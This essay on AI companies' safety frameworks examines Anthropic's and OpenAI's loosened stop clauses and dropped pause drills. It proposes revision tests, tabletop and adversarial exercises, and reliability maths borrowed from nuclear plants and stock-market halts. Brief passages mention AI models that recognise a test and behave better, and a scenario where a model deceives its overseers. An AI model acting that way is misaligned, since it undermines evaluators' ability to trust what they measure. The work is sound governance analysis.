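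GovAI preferred the third, but thought the change made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would also have been a credible warning to governments, and a Risk Report admitting high risk would not get the same reaction. GovAI worried less about this than others did, partly because it had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. It also observed that Anthropic used to begin with strong safeguards that it might lower if rivals did less, and now begins with weaker ones that it might raise.

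Existing protections stayed in place, which counts in Anthropic's favour. However, GovAI noted that the rewrite dropped radiological and nuclear risks and all references to cyber operations from the policy without explanation. The policy had never set a formal threshold for hacking, but it had listed hacking as an ability under active assessment. In April, less than two months after the rewrite, Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public because of the model's hacking ability.

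GovAI's comparison leaves out a time-limited pause. Anthropic could have committed to stop for, say, three months, publish its evidence, and then decide whether to continue. That would still have warned governments, with much less risk of falling behind competitors. GovAI did suggest other commitments Anthropic could have made alone, including minimum spending on its safety goals and board approval for models above a certain capability level.

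### A revision test

A company or an outsider can check any amendment by recording four things:

- how close the newest model is to each affected threshold, and when the company expects to cross it
- what the old text would require for that model and the next one
- what the new text would require
- any new evidence that the danger is smaller than the company had thought.

A revision fails the test if the old text would soon have required a stop or a stronger safeguard, the new text doesn't, and no new evidence suggests the danger is smaller. Ideally, the company completes the record before the board votes. Outsiders can repeat the test later, when they know how quickly the models improved.

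| Revision | Distance to the threshold | What the old text would have required | New evidence of less danger? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic 2.2 | Crossing not ruled out later that month | Security against more kinds of insider | An argument, but apparently no new evidence |
| Anthropic 3.0, entry-level research | Hard to rule out two weeks earlier | A written safety argument, but no stop | No |
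| Anthropic 3.0, dramatic acceleration | Anthropic declared a similar threshold met eight and a half months later | Security against state-backed hackers, or probably a pause | No |
| Anthropic 3.4 | Plausibly crossed a week later | Much the same as the new text, but perhaps sooner | No |
| OpenAI 2025, biology | Treated as crossed three months later | Safeguards before release, as in the new text | Not needed |

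The third row is the most serious. If version 2.2 had still applied in November, Anthropic would have needed a level of security that Karnofsky had thought impossible to reach that soon without something like a pause.

The old clause might still not have produced a pause. Version 2.2 set out the steps of a pause only for missing ASL-3 safeguards, and left much of ASL-4 undefined. Anthropic could also have used the escape clause, since OpenAI had models of similar ability. The thresholds differ too, because the 2025 text concerned what a model could do, while the November finding rested partly on forecasts. Still, Anthropic removed a requirement that would probably have become very demanding within the year.

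The test is much less informative about motive. Anthropic issued five versions between 24 February and 8 July 2026, never more than 43 days apart, so every date in that period fell within 22 days of a revision. Any threshold crossed then would have been suspiciously close to an amendment. The direction of the changes is better evidence than their timing, but it is also ambiguous. A company under pressure will loosen rules that are about to hurt it, but an honest company may do the same because it learns most about a rule when it tries to apply it.

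Internal documents would help more. If staff drafted a change before they saw the latest test results, the results can't have prompted it. An investigator could also look for changes that the company rejected. If staff proposed equal numbers of stricter and looser versions and executives approved only the looser ones, that would be hard to explain by learning alone. The motive for version 3.0 is clearer, since Anthropic openly changed rules that it expected to be unable to keep, though people can still disagree about whether it should have changed them.

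### Making a revision harder

Anthropic only has to publish a new version by the day it takes effect, so outsiders may get no warning. It could instead promise that any looser rule takes effect 90 days after publication, while any stricter rule applies at once. The July revision would then have taken effect on 6 October, and Anthropic would have had to judge its models of 15 July under the May wording.

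A notice period also limits the harm a bad promise can do, because a company that found its clause foolish could announce a change and be free of it 90 days later. This answers much of Karnofsky's objection to rigid promises. But notice wouldn't have kept Anthropic's pause commitment in force until the November finding, because the February rewrite would have taken effect on 25 May.

Another remedy is to freeze the rules for a threshold as soon as a model produces an early-warning result. Medical researchers accept a similar restriction when they register a trial's main outcome in advance. Claude Opus 4.5 reached its warning scores for automated research in November 2025, so a freeze would have kept Anthropic from dropping that threshold the following February. But models can now stay close to a threshold for many months, and a permanent freeze would preserve mistakes. A company could also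 postpone its tests until it had amended the text. It would be simpler to judge each model under the rules in force when its training began, unless the new rules are stricter.

Requiring an independent body's consent would make it harder for executives to change a rule that is about to bind them. Anthropic's board only has to consult the Long-Term Benefit Trust about amendments. The trust already has to approve some Risk Reports, so letting it veto amendments that loosen the rules would be a modest extension of its powers. But Mowshowitz found that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust, and the trust doesn't appear to have objected publicly to version 3.0. A company could also ask an outside evaluator for a written opinion on each amendment and publish it before the vote. The evaluator couldn't block the amendment, but directors who disagreed would have to explain why.

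The easiest remedy is to publish a comparison of the old and new requirements. Anthropic already does part of this. By May 2026 its policy page linked to marked-up copies of version 2.2 and of each version from 3.1 onwards, but not of 3.0, the revision that changed the most. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on policy changes since the previous report. A marked-up copy shows which words changed but not whether the old words would have required a stop, which the developer could state in one sentence per change.

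Anthropic is more careful with the goals in its safety roadmap. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* preserves the original text of goals that the company has completed or substantially changed. In February 2026, for example, Anthropic set a goal that by 1 January 2027 it would be better at finding ways around its own safeguards than all its outside testers combined. It recorded success on 6 October. Anthropic has also committed to trying not to weaken these goals simply because it can't achieve them. It could adopt the same rule for its thresholds.

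Laws that require companies to publish changes can support some of these remedies. The protection a company chooses also has to cover the amendment procedure itself. Otherwise, the company could delete the 90-day rule and loosen a threshold the next day.

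## Drills and tabletop exercises

In May 2025, in section 7.1 of version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic committed to writing procedures for three kinds of incident and running exercises to make sure it was ready for them: a pause in training because a model had reached a capability threshold, a security breach involving a model's weights, and a severe flaw in a released model. It also promised to prepare its staff for a possible pause.

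A company can rehearse a pause through a tabletop exercise, in which the real decision-makers talk through a scripted scenario, or a drill, in which staff carry out all or part of the procedure on real systems. A partial drill can show whether engineers are able to stop a training run, but the company has to involve its executives to find out whether anyone would tell the engineers to stop it.

### What became of the promise

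Anthropic dropped the promise on 24 February 2026 in version 3.0 of its policy, which the changelog describes only as "a comprehensive rewrite". Some form of the promise had been in force for 29 months, since the first policy. Exercises are not among the seven governance commitments in version 3.0 or the eight in version 3.4.

Some of this work may continue under another document. Anthropic now uses separate documents for legal duties that go beyond its policy. *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) reports that one of these, the company's plan for complying with California's law, describes how Anthropic would respond to a safety incident. But a plan for incidents might not cover a pause, because a high test score can trigger a pause before any incident occurs.

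Anthropic's argument against pausing alone doesn't explain the change, since rivals gain nothing when its executives spend an afternoon rehearsing a pause. GovAI thought the company could have made more unilateral commitments with relatively little burden, and an annual exercise would have taken little effort. Anthropic also says it might still pause voluntarily, so it has a reason to practise.

OpenAI had made a similar promise earlier, in its December 2023 *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, which called for safety drills and recommended at least one a year. The drills were meant to help staff find good default responses to fast-moving emergencies and ways to withstand "the pressures of our business or our culture". OpenAI put its Preparedness team in charge of managing them, then dissolved the team in August 2026. By then its framework no longer listed drills among its internal governance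 measures. Both companies dropped the exercises from their frameworks in rewrites that also loosened their stop clauses.

The 2023 document contains an example that could have served as a script for a drill. The Preparedness team discovers a better prompting technique and forecasts that a model will reach the Critical level for hacking within six months. The advisory group accepts the evidence, the chief executive agrees, the board doesn't object, and training waits for safeguards. OpenAI had much less warning in August 2026, when it faced the same threshold with Astra after only a few days of alarming tests. A bigger weakness is that nobody in the example has a launch date to meet or a reason to disagree.

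No developer appears to have published an account of practising a training pause under its framework. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in October 2024, it admitted to four shortfalls, but did not list a failure to test its pause procedure among them. The company presumably thought it had kept its promise to test the procedure, but it didn't explain how.

In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute (2025) asked companies whether they had held a full live emergency drill in the past 12 months and whether they had tested their ability to return to an earlier model worldwide within 12 hours. *FLI AI Safety Index Survey Engagement* (2025) reports that OpenAI, xAI and Zhipu AI returned the survey, while Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek did not. A company could answer yes to the drill question without having practised a training pause, since a drill for a stolen model would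 also count.

### AI exercises so far

An early exercise with AI companies tested the response to a cyberattack rather than a pause clause. In June 2024 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) brought more than 50 people from governments and industry to Microsoft's offices in Reston, Virginia, for a four-hour simulation of a cyberattack involving an AI system, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation*. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI and Palantir sent officials. CISA didn't disclose the scenario. The main benefit its organiser described was that the agency and the companies learned whom to contact in an AI incident. CISA held a second exercise that September, and in January 2025 it published a guide to sharing information about AI incidents.

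An afternoon spent learning whom to call is worthwhile, because a halt could easily fail if people don't know. But the participants presumably all wanted to defeat the attacker, and none of them had to give up a product to do so.

Other exercises are closer to strategy games. In Intelligence Rising, teams play governments and AI companies through years of imagined AI progress. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on the experience of people who had run 43 of these games. Races between the teams were destabilising, and players often reached international agreements that then came under strain.

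The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, drew on about 25 tabletop exercises when it wrote its scenario *AI 2027* (2025). The scenario's two endings diverge when a committee overseeing the leading company has to decide whether to slow down after finding evidence that the company's newest model is deceiving it. This choice is very close to a decision about a stop clause. In RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise, described in 2025, players acted as senior US national security officials during cyberattacks by AI agents that nobody controlled. Their response depended heavily on whom they blamed.

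These games can give players a feel for an AI race, and the organisers never intended them to test a particular company. Most players stood in for the real decision-makers. They also had no framework to follow, so nobody could judge a decision to be a breach. To test a stop clause, organisers need a company's actual text, its own executives and an answer they wrote down beforehand.

### How nuclear plants practise

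American nuclear plants have to practise for accidents, and outsiders grade the results. The requirement followed the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. Under the rules in force in 2025, each plant held a full exercise at least every two years, generally with state and local authorities, and smaller drills in between. Over eight years, the plant had to vary its scenarios to include an attack on the site, an emergency that escalated rapidly, and one in which little or no radiation escaped, so staff couldn't assume that every exercise would end in an evacuation.

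The plant sent the scenario to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) at least 60 days before the exercise but kept it from the players. Written objectives set out what each group had to demonstrate. NRC inspectors watched the plant's staff, and evaluators from the Federal Emergency Management Agency graded the state and local authorities. Some criteria were simple. For example, operators had 15 minutes to classify an emergency once the signs were available, and another 15 to notify the authorities after declaring it. Afterwards the plant's staff critiqued their own performance, and inspectors checked whether they had noticed their mistakes.

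Plants also tracked the share of their classifications, notifications and recommendations for protecting the public that were accurate and on time. If it fell below 90 percent over two years, the NRC stepped up its inspections. Local authorities had to correct a serious failure within about four months, often through a repeat exercise. If the NRC found that a plant's preparations no longer gave reasonable assurance of protecting the public, and nobody fixed the problem within four months, the NRC would decide whether to shut down the reactor.

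An AI company could copy most of this, but it would need to hold exercises more often because in two years it might replace its flagship model several times and rewrite its framework. An exercise every six months, and another after any major change to the framework, would be more sensible. The company could also bar itself from releasing its next major model after a failed exercise until it passes a repeat. But without a regulator, executives could rewrite that rule like any other clause.

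The nuclear and AI industries differ most in what their exercises need to test. Nuclear exercises mainly test competence, because reactor operators who see signs of a damaged core have little reason to call it a minor fault, and no competitor is about to overtake them while they deal with it. An AI company also has to test whether its leaders are willing to stop, so its scenario should give them reasons to continue, such as a chance to dismiss the problem as minor or a competitor close to overtaking them.

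### Nine days before launch

The following exercise is invented, but a company could run it in a day. Seven people play themselves: the chief executive, the officer in charge of the framework, the heads of evaluation, product and infrastructure, the general counsel, and the director who chairs the board's safety committee. The exercise simulates nine days in six hours, with 40 minutes for each day. A controller sends the players new pieces of information, called injects, by email and telephone. Outsiders play the customer and the press, and independent observers record what happens.

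The company's fictional framework has a rule-out standard for biological weapons, with a limit of 5 percent. The company can't share a model over that limit with anyone outside until a special filter is ready, which will take five more weeks.

The players also learn that the model had a 10 percent chance of being over the threshold before testing, and that the company's test flags 80 percent of models over the threshold and 20 percent of models under it. A score of 60 or more counts as a flag.

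| Time | Inject | Decision to record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 days before launch | The model scores 63, with a margin of error of 7 points either way | Does the company treat the model as over the threshold, and what is the probability? |
| 7 days | A rival releases a model that seems equally capable and has no special filter | Does the release change what the framework requires? |
| 6 days | A rerun gives a score of 55, but one tester objects that the model had fewer attempts | Does the rerun count, and what is the probability now? |
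| 4 days | A customer worth $400 million a year asks for private access on the original date | Does the stop cover private access? |
| 2 days | The head of product proposes counting only the danger that the model adds to rivals' models, and the board could vote tonight | Who may approve the change, and would it apply to this model? |
| Launch morning | Logs show that 2,000 customers in a test group already have the model, because nobody cancelled a scheduled release | Who closes the access, and how quickly? |

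The first result is ambiguous because the true score could well be below 60, and because a model flagged by this test has only a 31 percent chance of being over the threshold. The players may reasonably believe the model is safe, but the rule still requires them to hold it back.

The players may disagree about how much weight to give the rerun, but they don't need to settle this, because the probability stays well above the 5 percent limit under either of two assumptions. If the rerun was as good as the original test and independent of it, the probability falls to 10 percent. If the smaller number of attempts meant that the rerun would have flagged only 50 percent of models over the threshold and 10 percent of models under it, the probability falls to about 20 percent. A group that debates the rerun for an hour without checking it against the limit has probably forgotten its own rule.

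The customer's call tests the scope of the stop. The fictional rule covers anyone outside the company, so it applies even to a private preview for a trusted partner, which many people would consider less than a release. The launch-morning inject tests whether the order reached the people who run the systems. The players will be tired and probably relieved by then, so it is a good time to surprise them with a problem.

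Before the exercise, the organisers write down what counts as a pass, and the board's safety committee signs it:

- Within 40 minutes of the first result, the person named in the framework records a finding, a probability and the reasons for both.
- Before the next simulated day ends, that person issues a written order stating what stops, who is responsible for it and what would end it.
- Nobody authorises access for outsiders until the filter is ready or the recorded probability is below 5 percent.
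- Anyone who relies on the rival's release cites a passage that allows it and shows that the company meets every condition.
- The players don't apply the proposed amendment to this model.
- Staff close the forgotten access within 15 minutes of the alert.

The company fails the whole exercise if it authorises early access or uses the amendment. If it falls short in any other way, it fixes the problem and repeats that part of the exercise within 90 days.

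The organisers should grade the people and the framework separately. At Anthropic or OpenAI, leaders could amend the text two days before a launch without breaking its rules. If they did so in the exercise, the stop would fail because of a flaw in the framework, and the remedy would be a better amendment rule. If the organisers tried to write an answer key for a real framework and couldn't agree on what it requires, they would have found a flaw before the exercise began.

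If exercises never rewarded a launch, players would soon learn that the right answer in an exercise is always to stop, and they might decide that the whole procedure is unrealistic. The company therefore needs a second version that begins identically, but in which two proper reruns come back clean and the probability falls to 2.7 percent. Players pass this version by launching on time. They shouldn't know which version they are playing.

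Within a week, the company would assign someone to fix each fault and set a deadline. Because the scenario needs no real information about pathogens, the company could safely publish the date of the exercise, the players' job titles, an outline of the scenario and the result.

### An exercise with an opponent

In the ordinary version, the organisers introduce temptations on a schedule. In an adversarial version, they give a second team the same evidence and ask it to get the model launched on the original date without lying or breaking a written rule. The team might consist of a product manager, a lawyer and a researcher who knows the tests well. The real decision-makers respond to each route the team proposes, and a referee rules on whether the framework permits it.

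Reading the text for its most permissive meaning would reveal some of these routes, but others depend on people and timing.

| Route | What the team would argue or do | What would block it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dispute the test | The questions leaked into the training data, so the flag is void | A rule that a void test counts as no evidence, which leaves the burden of proof on the company |
| Rename the launch | A "research preview" for 50,000 people isn't a release | A definition based on who has access |
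| Offer a substitute | A simpler filter, ready on Friday, is just as good | A pass mark for filters, fixed before anyone builds one |
| Choose the moment | Ask the deputy while the chief executive is on a flight | A rule that only the person who ordered the stop, or the board, can lift it |
| Divide the request | Ask for ten small exceptions, each reasonable | A limit on the total |
| Exhaust the opposition | Call another meeting every day until someone gives in | A rule that reopening the question requires new evidence |

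Some of the team's arguments will be right. A test with leaked questions may be worthless, and a simpler filter may be good enough. The exercise is useful partly because it makes the company decide in advance what evidence would justify claims like these. The referee should record which arguments succeeded on their merits and which succeeded because the text was loosely worded or the defenders were worn out.

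The nuclear industry does something similar for security. Since 2005, US law has required that a mock attacking force try to get past a plant's guards at least every three years. The attackers train for the task and look for weaknesses that the plant's own staff may have stopped noticing.

An adversarial exercise works only if the organisers accept its result. In Millennium Challenge 2002, a US military war game that cost about $250 million, the retired Marine general Paul Van Riper commanded the opposing side. He used motorcycle messengers to avoid electronic surveillance, then sank 16 American ships in a simulated surprise attack. The organisers returned the ships to the game and restricted what his side could do. They had some reason to continue, since thousands of people still had other things to practise. But a company that ruled out the opposing team's best argument halfway through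 a drill would learn very little. It should let the argument succeed, record it, and then restart the scenario.

The exercise also produces a list of ways to evade the company's own rules. Executives under pressure would probably find most of them anyway, but the list would make this easier. The board could keep the full list and share it with executives only once each gap has a fix.

### When nothing is at stake

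The main objection to these exercises is that participants know the situation isn't real. A chief executive who cancels an imaginary launch loses no revenue, and observers are recording what he or she says. Evaluators have the same problem with AI models that recognise a test and behave better than they otherwise would.

The fact that the scenario is imaginary matters much more for some findings than for others. A drill can still reveal that a deputy doesn't know she has the authority to stop a launch, or that an infrastructure team has never heard of the test group with 2,000 customers. But a chief executive can easily turn down an imaginary $400 million, so his refusal is weak evidence of what he would do with a real customer. Accepting the money is more informative, because he is unlikely to be stricter when the money is real.

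The easiest way for companies to make exercises more realistic is to require the executives themselves to take part. If the chief executive sends a deputy, the exercise tests somebody who won't make the decision, and staff will infer that the subject isn't important to the chief executive. A company can also attach real consequences to performance in an exercise, as the NRC does. For example, the board could make part of the executives' bonuses depend on the grade. Executives would then have a reason to want easy scenarios, so somebody outside management should write them.

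Unannounced exercises test knowledge and availability very well because staff can't prepare, for example by rereading the framework the night before. The head of evaluation receives a message that an exercise has begun, with no earlier warning. The stakes are no more real than in an announced exercise, because participants still know that it is an exercise.

In a planted-evidence exercise, a few people insert an invented result into the real evaluation process with the board's permission, and everyone else responds as though it were true. For a day or two, the decision-makers believe they may have to give up a launch. This tests their willingness to do so more directly than any other exercise, but it is also the exercise most likely to cause harm.

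A surprise exercise can trigger a false public alert, as one did in Hawaii on 13 January 2018. A supervisor at the state's emergency management agency started an unannounced missile drill during a shift change. The recorded message contained the word "exercise" but also the sentence "This is not a drill", and an employee who said he believed the threat was real sent a missile warning to phones across the state. The agency took 38 minutes to send a correction.

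A company that plants evidence therefore needs firm limits:

- At least three people know the truth, including a director and someone outside the company, and one of them is always available to end the test.
- The test ends after 48 hours at most, and earlier if anyone is about to tell customers, the government or the press.
- Nobody who has seen the false result may trade the company's shares until the organisers have revealed it.
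- The invented result can't trigger any step that is hard to reverse, such as deleting weights or cutting off a hospital.
- The organisers remove the result from the safety records afterwards, and nobody faces punishment for having believed it.

Even with these limits, staff may suspect that the next alarming result is also planted, which could delay the response to a real emergency by hours. Everyone would have to treat each result as genuine until the organisers revealed otherwise, and a company should probably plant evidence no more than once a year. It should also tell staff in general terms that it does this. They will then resent it less, though they will be a little more likely to guess that a result is planted.

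Stopping some live work during an exercise would create some of the disruption of a real pause. When the players order a pause, engineers could pause a training run that nobody needs urgently, which would connect the decision to the systems that have to carry it out. Technology companies already accept this kind of disruption. Since 2006, Google has run company-wide exercises in which staff deliberately disable real systems to see whether the rest of the company can cope.

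A company could extend the idea to its products. Once a year, it would pick a minor release at random and delay it by two weeks, with exceptions only for safety. Unlike in a tabletop exercise, the product team would risk disappointing customers and missing targets, and its managers would ask executives for an exemption. If the release went out on day five because a sales director had complained, the board would learn that commercial pressure can override a pause at the company. The delay would still be far shorter and less painful than holding back a flagship model for six months while a rival took the lead, which no company is likely to do just for practice.

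## How much a passed drill proves

A company could pass every drill for years and still fail to stop when it has to. Engineers face a similar problem with safety devices that rarely operate, such as the valve that keeps a storage tank from overflowing when the normal controls fail. They can calculate what a test of such a device is worth. Much of their method applies to stop clauses, although a stop clause, unlike a valve, works only if people agree to carry it out. The failure rates and costs in the examples below are invented, because nobody has measured them for an AI company.

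### Multiplying the steps

For a stop to work, staff have to measure the danger, judge the evidence, order the stop, carry it out and keep it in force. If each step works 90 percent of the time and the steps fail independently, all five will work about 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵). For all five to work 90 percent of the time, each would have to work about 98 percent of the time.

Drilling the easy steps therefore achieves little if a hard one is unreliable. Suppose four steps each work 99 percent of the time, but the chief executive orders a required stop only 60 percent of the time. The whole chain then works 58 percent of the time, and perfecting the four easy steps would raise that only to 60 percent.

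The steps aren't independent if one person controls several of them. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes the final judgement, orders any halt and approves changes to the *Preparedness Framework*. Suppose this person is willing to stop in 90 percent of cases, and that judging, ordering and holding all succeed in those cases and all fail in the rest. If measuring and carrying out each still work 90 percent of the time, the chain works 0.9³, or 73 percent, of the time. This is higher than the 59 percent for five independent steps because the three failures happen together.

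A shared cause of failure makes backups less effective. If two officers can each order a stop, and each independently fails to do so 10 percent of the time, both will fail only 1 percent of the time. But if the second officer always defers to the first, both will fail 10 percent of the time, so the second officer adds no protection.

Even slight dependence between components can make a system fail much more often. Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Calculation of PFD using RBD*, give the example of a system with three identical devices, at least two of which must work. A tenth of each device's failures have a cause that disables all three, and these shared causes account for about 87 percent of the system's failures. Their formulas imply that the system fails about 6.5 times as often as it would if every failure were independent.

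Engineers represent a shared cause of failure as an extra component on which the whole system depends. In an AI company, that component would be the chief executive's willingness to stop. An unwilling executive can get around the clause by amending it, even if colleagues have judged the evidence correctly.

### Faults that nobody notices between tests

Like a safety device, a stop procedure can break without anyone noticing until someone tests it or needs it. The one person who knew how to lock the checkpoints may have left, or the instructions may describe computers the company no longer uses. A procedure that told OpenAI's staff to call the Preparedness team would have stopped working in August 2026, when the company dissolved the team.

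The probability of failure on demand is the chance that a safety device does not work at the moment it is needed. Suppose hidden faults arise at a constant rate of *r* a year, and that a test every *T* years finds and fixes all of them. The chance that the procedure is still sound *t* years after a test is e^(−*rt*), so the chance that it contains a fault is 1 − e^(−*rt*). The real emergency could come at any time between tests, so the relevant figure is the average of this chance from *t* = 0 to *t* = *T*:

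average probability of failure = 1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

When *rT* is small, this is roughly *rT*/2, because a fault that appears at a random time goes unnoticed for half the interval on average. If a fault arises about once every five years, *r* is 0.2.

| Time between tests | Average chance of failure | Chance of failure just before the next test | Shortcut, *rT*/2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
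| 3 months | 2.5% | 5% | 2.5% |
| 1 year | 9% | 18% | 10% |
| 2 years | 18% | 33% | 20% |
| 5 years | 37% | 63% | 50% |

One fault every five years is probably optimistic for a company that reorganises its teams and replaces its models several times a year. If a fault arises about once a year, annual tests leave an average failure probability of 37 percent, and the company would have to test every three months to cut it to about 12 percent.

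The formula also holds only if a test finds every fault. Suppose faults arise once every five years, but an annual drill can detect only 60 percent of them, perhaps because it doesn't cover the cloud partners' systems. The rest accumulate, and the average failure probability over the first five years is about 22 percent instead of 9 percent.

The US stock exchanges found faults like these in their rule for halting trading during a crash. The most severe halt closes the market for the rest of the day, and in 2019 the exchanges prepared to test how they would reopen the next morning. Before the test began, they discovered two problems that no crash had exposed, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021): the exchanges had different plans for reopening, and a data system would have rejected the main exchanges' closing prices during such a halt.

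### How many clean drills are enough

Suppose a company has passed all *n* of its drills. If its true chance of failing a drill is *p*, the chance of passing them all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95 percent upper limit on *p* is the value at which that chance is 5 percent, which is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*).

| Clean drills in a row | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 95% |
| 5 | 45% |
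| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

At two drills a year, a company would need almost 30 years to complete 59 drills. A single failure also greatly weakens the evidence, since nine passes in ten drills give an upper limit of 39 percent on the failure rate.

These limits are the highest failure rates reasonably compatible with the record, so they are much higher than a best guess. Someone who initially thought every failure rate equally likely would estimate 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* clean drills, which is 14 percent after five and 8 percent after ten. That estimate still depends on all the drills having tested the same thing. If the company has changed its chief executive, its computers and its framework since the first drill, the early passes are mostly evidence about an old procedure.

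Industrial engineers can get around this problem because they have many copies of the same device. Lundteigen and Rausand describe a component so reliable that annual tests would find it working about 56 times before the first failure. A plant with 25 of them can expect to find a failure about every second year, which is enough to start estimating the rate. An AI company has only one chief executive and one stop procedure, but it could pool its results with other companies' if they all ran similar drills and published the failures.

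### Stock market halts

Trading halts show what happens when a rarely used stop rule is triggered. Under the US rule, all stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 share index falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 percent. These two halts don't apply in the last 35 minutes of the day. A fall of 20 percent closes the market until the next day. The exchanges adopted these triggers in 2012, and the market didn't reach any of them for almost eight years.

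It then fell 7 percent on four days in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread.

| Date | Time of halt (Eastern) | Lowest point that day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 9 March | 9:34:13 am | −8.0% |
| 12 March | 9:35:44 am | −9.6% |
| 16 March | 9:30:01 am, one second after opening | −12.2% |
| 18 March | 12:56:17 pm | −9.8% |

The rule worked each time. More than 9,000 stocks stopped trading promptly, and all the stocks in the index were trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Little trading continued after the halts began. About 5,000 options trades went through, and the exchanges cancelled them. The Chicago futures exchange, CME, stopped trading about a minute late each time because it had to do so by hand after hearing the news on a conference call, and around 4,400 contracts changed hands in the meantime.

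Four successes would give an upper limit of 53 percent on the failure rate by the formula for clean drills. Engineers can inspect the software and the industry tests it four times a year, which gives much better grounds for confidence. Similar rules have worked elsewhere. South Korea halts trading when its main index falls by 8, 15 or 20 percent, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea triggers circuit breaker on KOSPI amid big tech sell-offs* (2026). On 6 November 2026 it did so for the tenth time that year, according to The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026).

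It is less certain that the American halts did any good. The Working Group, made up of exchanges and advisers from trading firms, concluded that they appeared to have calmed the market without causing harm. The SEC, the US market regulator, made the rule permanent in its *Notice of Filing of Amendment No. 1 and Order Granting Accelerated Approval* (2022). It accepted that the halts worked as designed and did no apparent harm, but found the evidence on calming inconclusive. Three of the halts came within minutes of the opening, so there was almost no earlier trading to compare, and prices usually settle down as the day goes on anyway.

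Other research is mixed. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* finds that prices became more volatile immediately after trading resumed, but that the halts helped stabilise the market overall. *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility* is more favourable, though it comes from the World Federation of Exchanges, an industry group whose members run such halts. A drill could not have shown whether halts help, because it tests only whether trading stops on time.

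A trigger can also change behaviour before anyone reaches it. Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, find that prices become much more volatile as the market nears a halt, which makes the halt more likely. The Working Group saw no sign of this "magnet effect" at 7 or 13 percent. In China, however, a new rule halted trading on 4 and 7 January 2016, and regulators suspended it within days. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* concludes that the rule failed to stabilise the market and added to volatility. Managers at an AI company who expect a test to trigger a stop might similarly rush a release before the results arrive, or keep a training run just below the size that requires a test.

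The American rule avoids most of the difficulties of a stop clause. Its trigger is a number that a separate company calculates every second, whereas a capability threshold usually depends on ambiguous evidence. The halt requires no decision that someone could be talked out of. All the exchanges stop together, so none loses customers to a rival. The first two halts end automatically after 15 minutes, and the exchanges can't change the rule without the SEC's approval. CME's staff did have to act, but they had no reason to refuse.

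An AI company can copy the automatic trigger only where a machine can detect the condition. Examples include OpenAI's automatic stop for a model that reaches the internet during training, and a pause when a run reaches a set amount of computation, unless staff have completed the required tests. Nobody knows how to write such a rule for a condition like "the model could significantly help a novice make a biological weapon".

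The exchanges' way of learning from rare events would be easier to copy. They must report to the SEC within six months of any halt and review the rule after any fall of more than 5 percent, even if trading never stops. An AI company could review every model that comes close to a threshold, which would give it many more cases to learn from than actual stops would.

### False stops

A company could make its clause almost certain to take effect by stopping at the slightest doubt, but it would then stop constantly. Engineers therefore measure false stops separately. They call this measure the "spurious trip rate", and it is one of three in *Calculation of system reliability metrics*.

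A false stop can waste time and weaken the rule. The first American halts, on 27 October 1997, came after the market had fallen only 4.5 percent and then about 7 percent, and the second closed the market for the day. The triggers were a fixed number of points, and share prices had risen so much that a fall of that size was no longer a crash. The industry thought the halts unjustified, and in 1998 the exchanges raised the triggers to 10, 20 and 30 percent. After the market fell about 9 percent within minutes on 6 May 2010 without triggering a halt, the exchanges lowered the triggers to their present levels. MIT Sloan reports that Chen has also questioned whether the market needed to pause so often in 2020.

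An AI company faces a similar trade-off when it decides how many people must agree to a stop. Suppose five of its next 100 models will cross a threshold. The company has two independent panels, and each misses 20 percent of crossings and wrongly reports a crossing for 10 percent of the other models. A false stop costs $2 billion.

| Who can stop a model | False stops | Missed crossings | Total cost if a miss costs $10 billion | Total cost if a miss costs $100 billion |
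| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Either panel | 18 | 0.2 | $38 billion | $56 billion |
| One panel, with no second opinion | 9.5 | 1 | $29 billion | $119 billion |
| Both panels together | 1 | 1.8 | $20 billion | $182 billion |

With these figures, letting either panel order a stop is best if a missed crossing costs more than about $21 billion, and requiring both to agree is best if it costs less. If a catastrophe would cost $500 billion, a missed crossing has an expected cost of $100 billion if it leads to catastrophe one time in five, but only $10 billion if it does so one time in fifty. People who agree about the panels' accuracy could therefore want opposite rules if they disagree about how often a missed crossing would lead to catastrophe.

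Making false stops less expensive would reduce the disagreement. If the company could clear a wrongly stopped model within days, at a cost of $300 million, letting either panel order a stop would be best whenever a miss cost more than about $3 billion. The exchanges take a similar approach, halting trading for 15 minutes at a low threshold and closing the market only at a much higher one. A company could let either panel order a one-week pause and require more evidence to extend it. But if the evidence were unclear after a week, the pause would have to continue by default. Otherwise, executives could just wait for it to end.

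### Working procedures and willing leaders

Drills are good evidence of whether a procedure works. Suppose a company with a sound procedure passes 95 percent of its drills, while one with a broken procedure passes 20 percent. An observer who at first thought the two equally likely would be 83 percent confident in the procedure after one pass and 96 percent after two.

Drills are much worse at showing whether leaders would order a real pause. Leaders who would stop with billions of dollars at stake might pass 95 percent of drills, but those who wouldn't might still pass 90 percent, because a drill puts no real money at stake. At those rates, ten passes in a row would raise an observer's confidence that the leaders are willing to stop from 50 percent to only 63 percent. One failure would be stronger evidence against their willingness than all ten passes would be for it.

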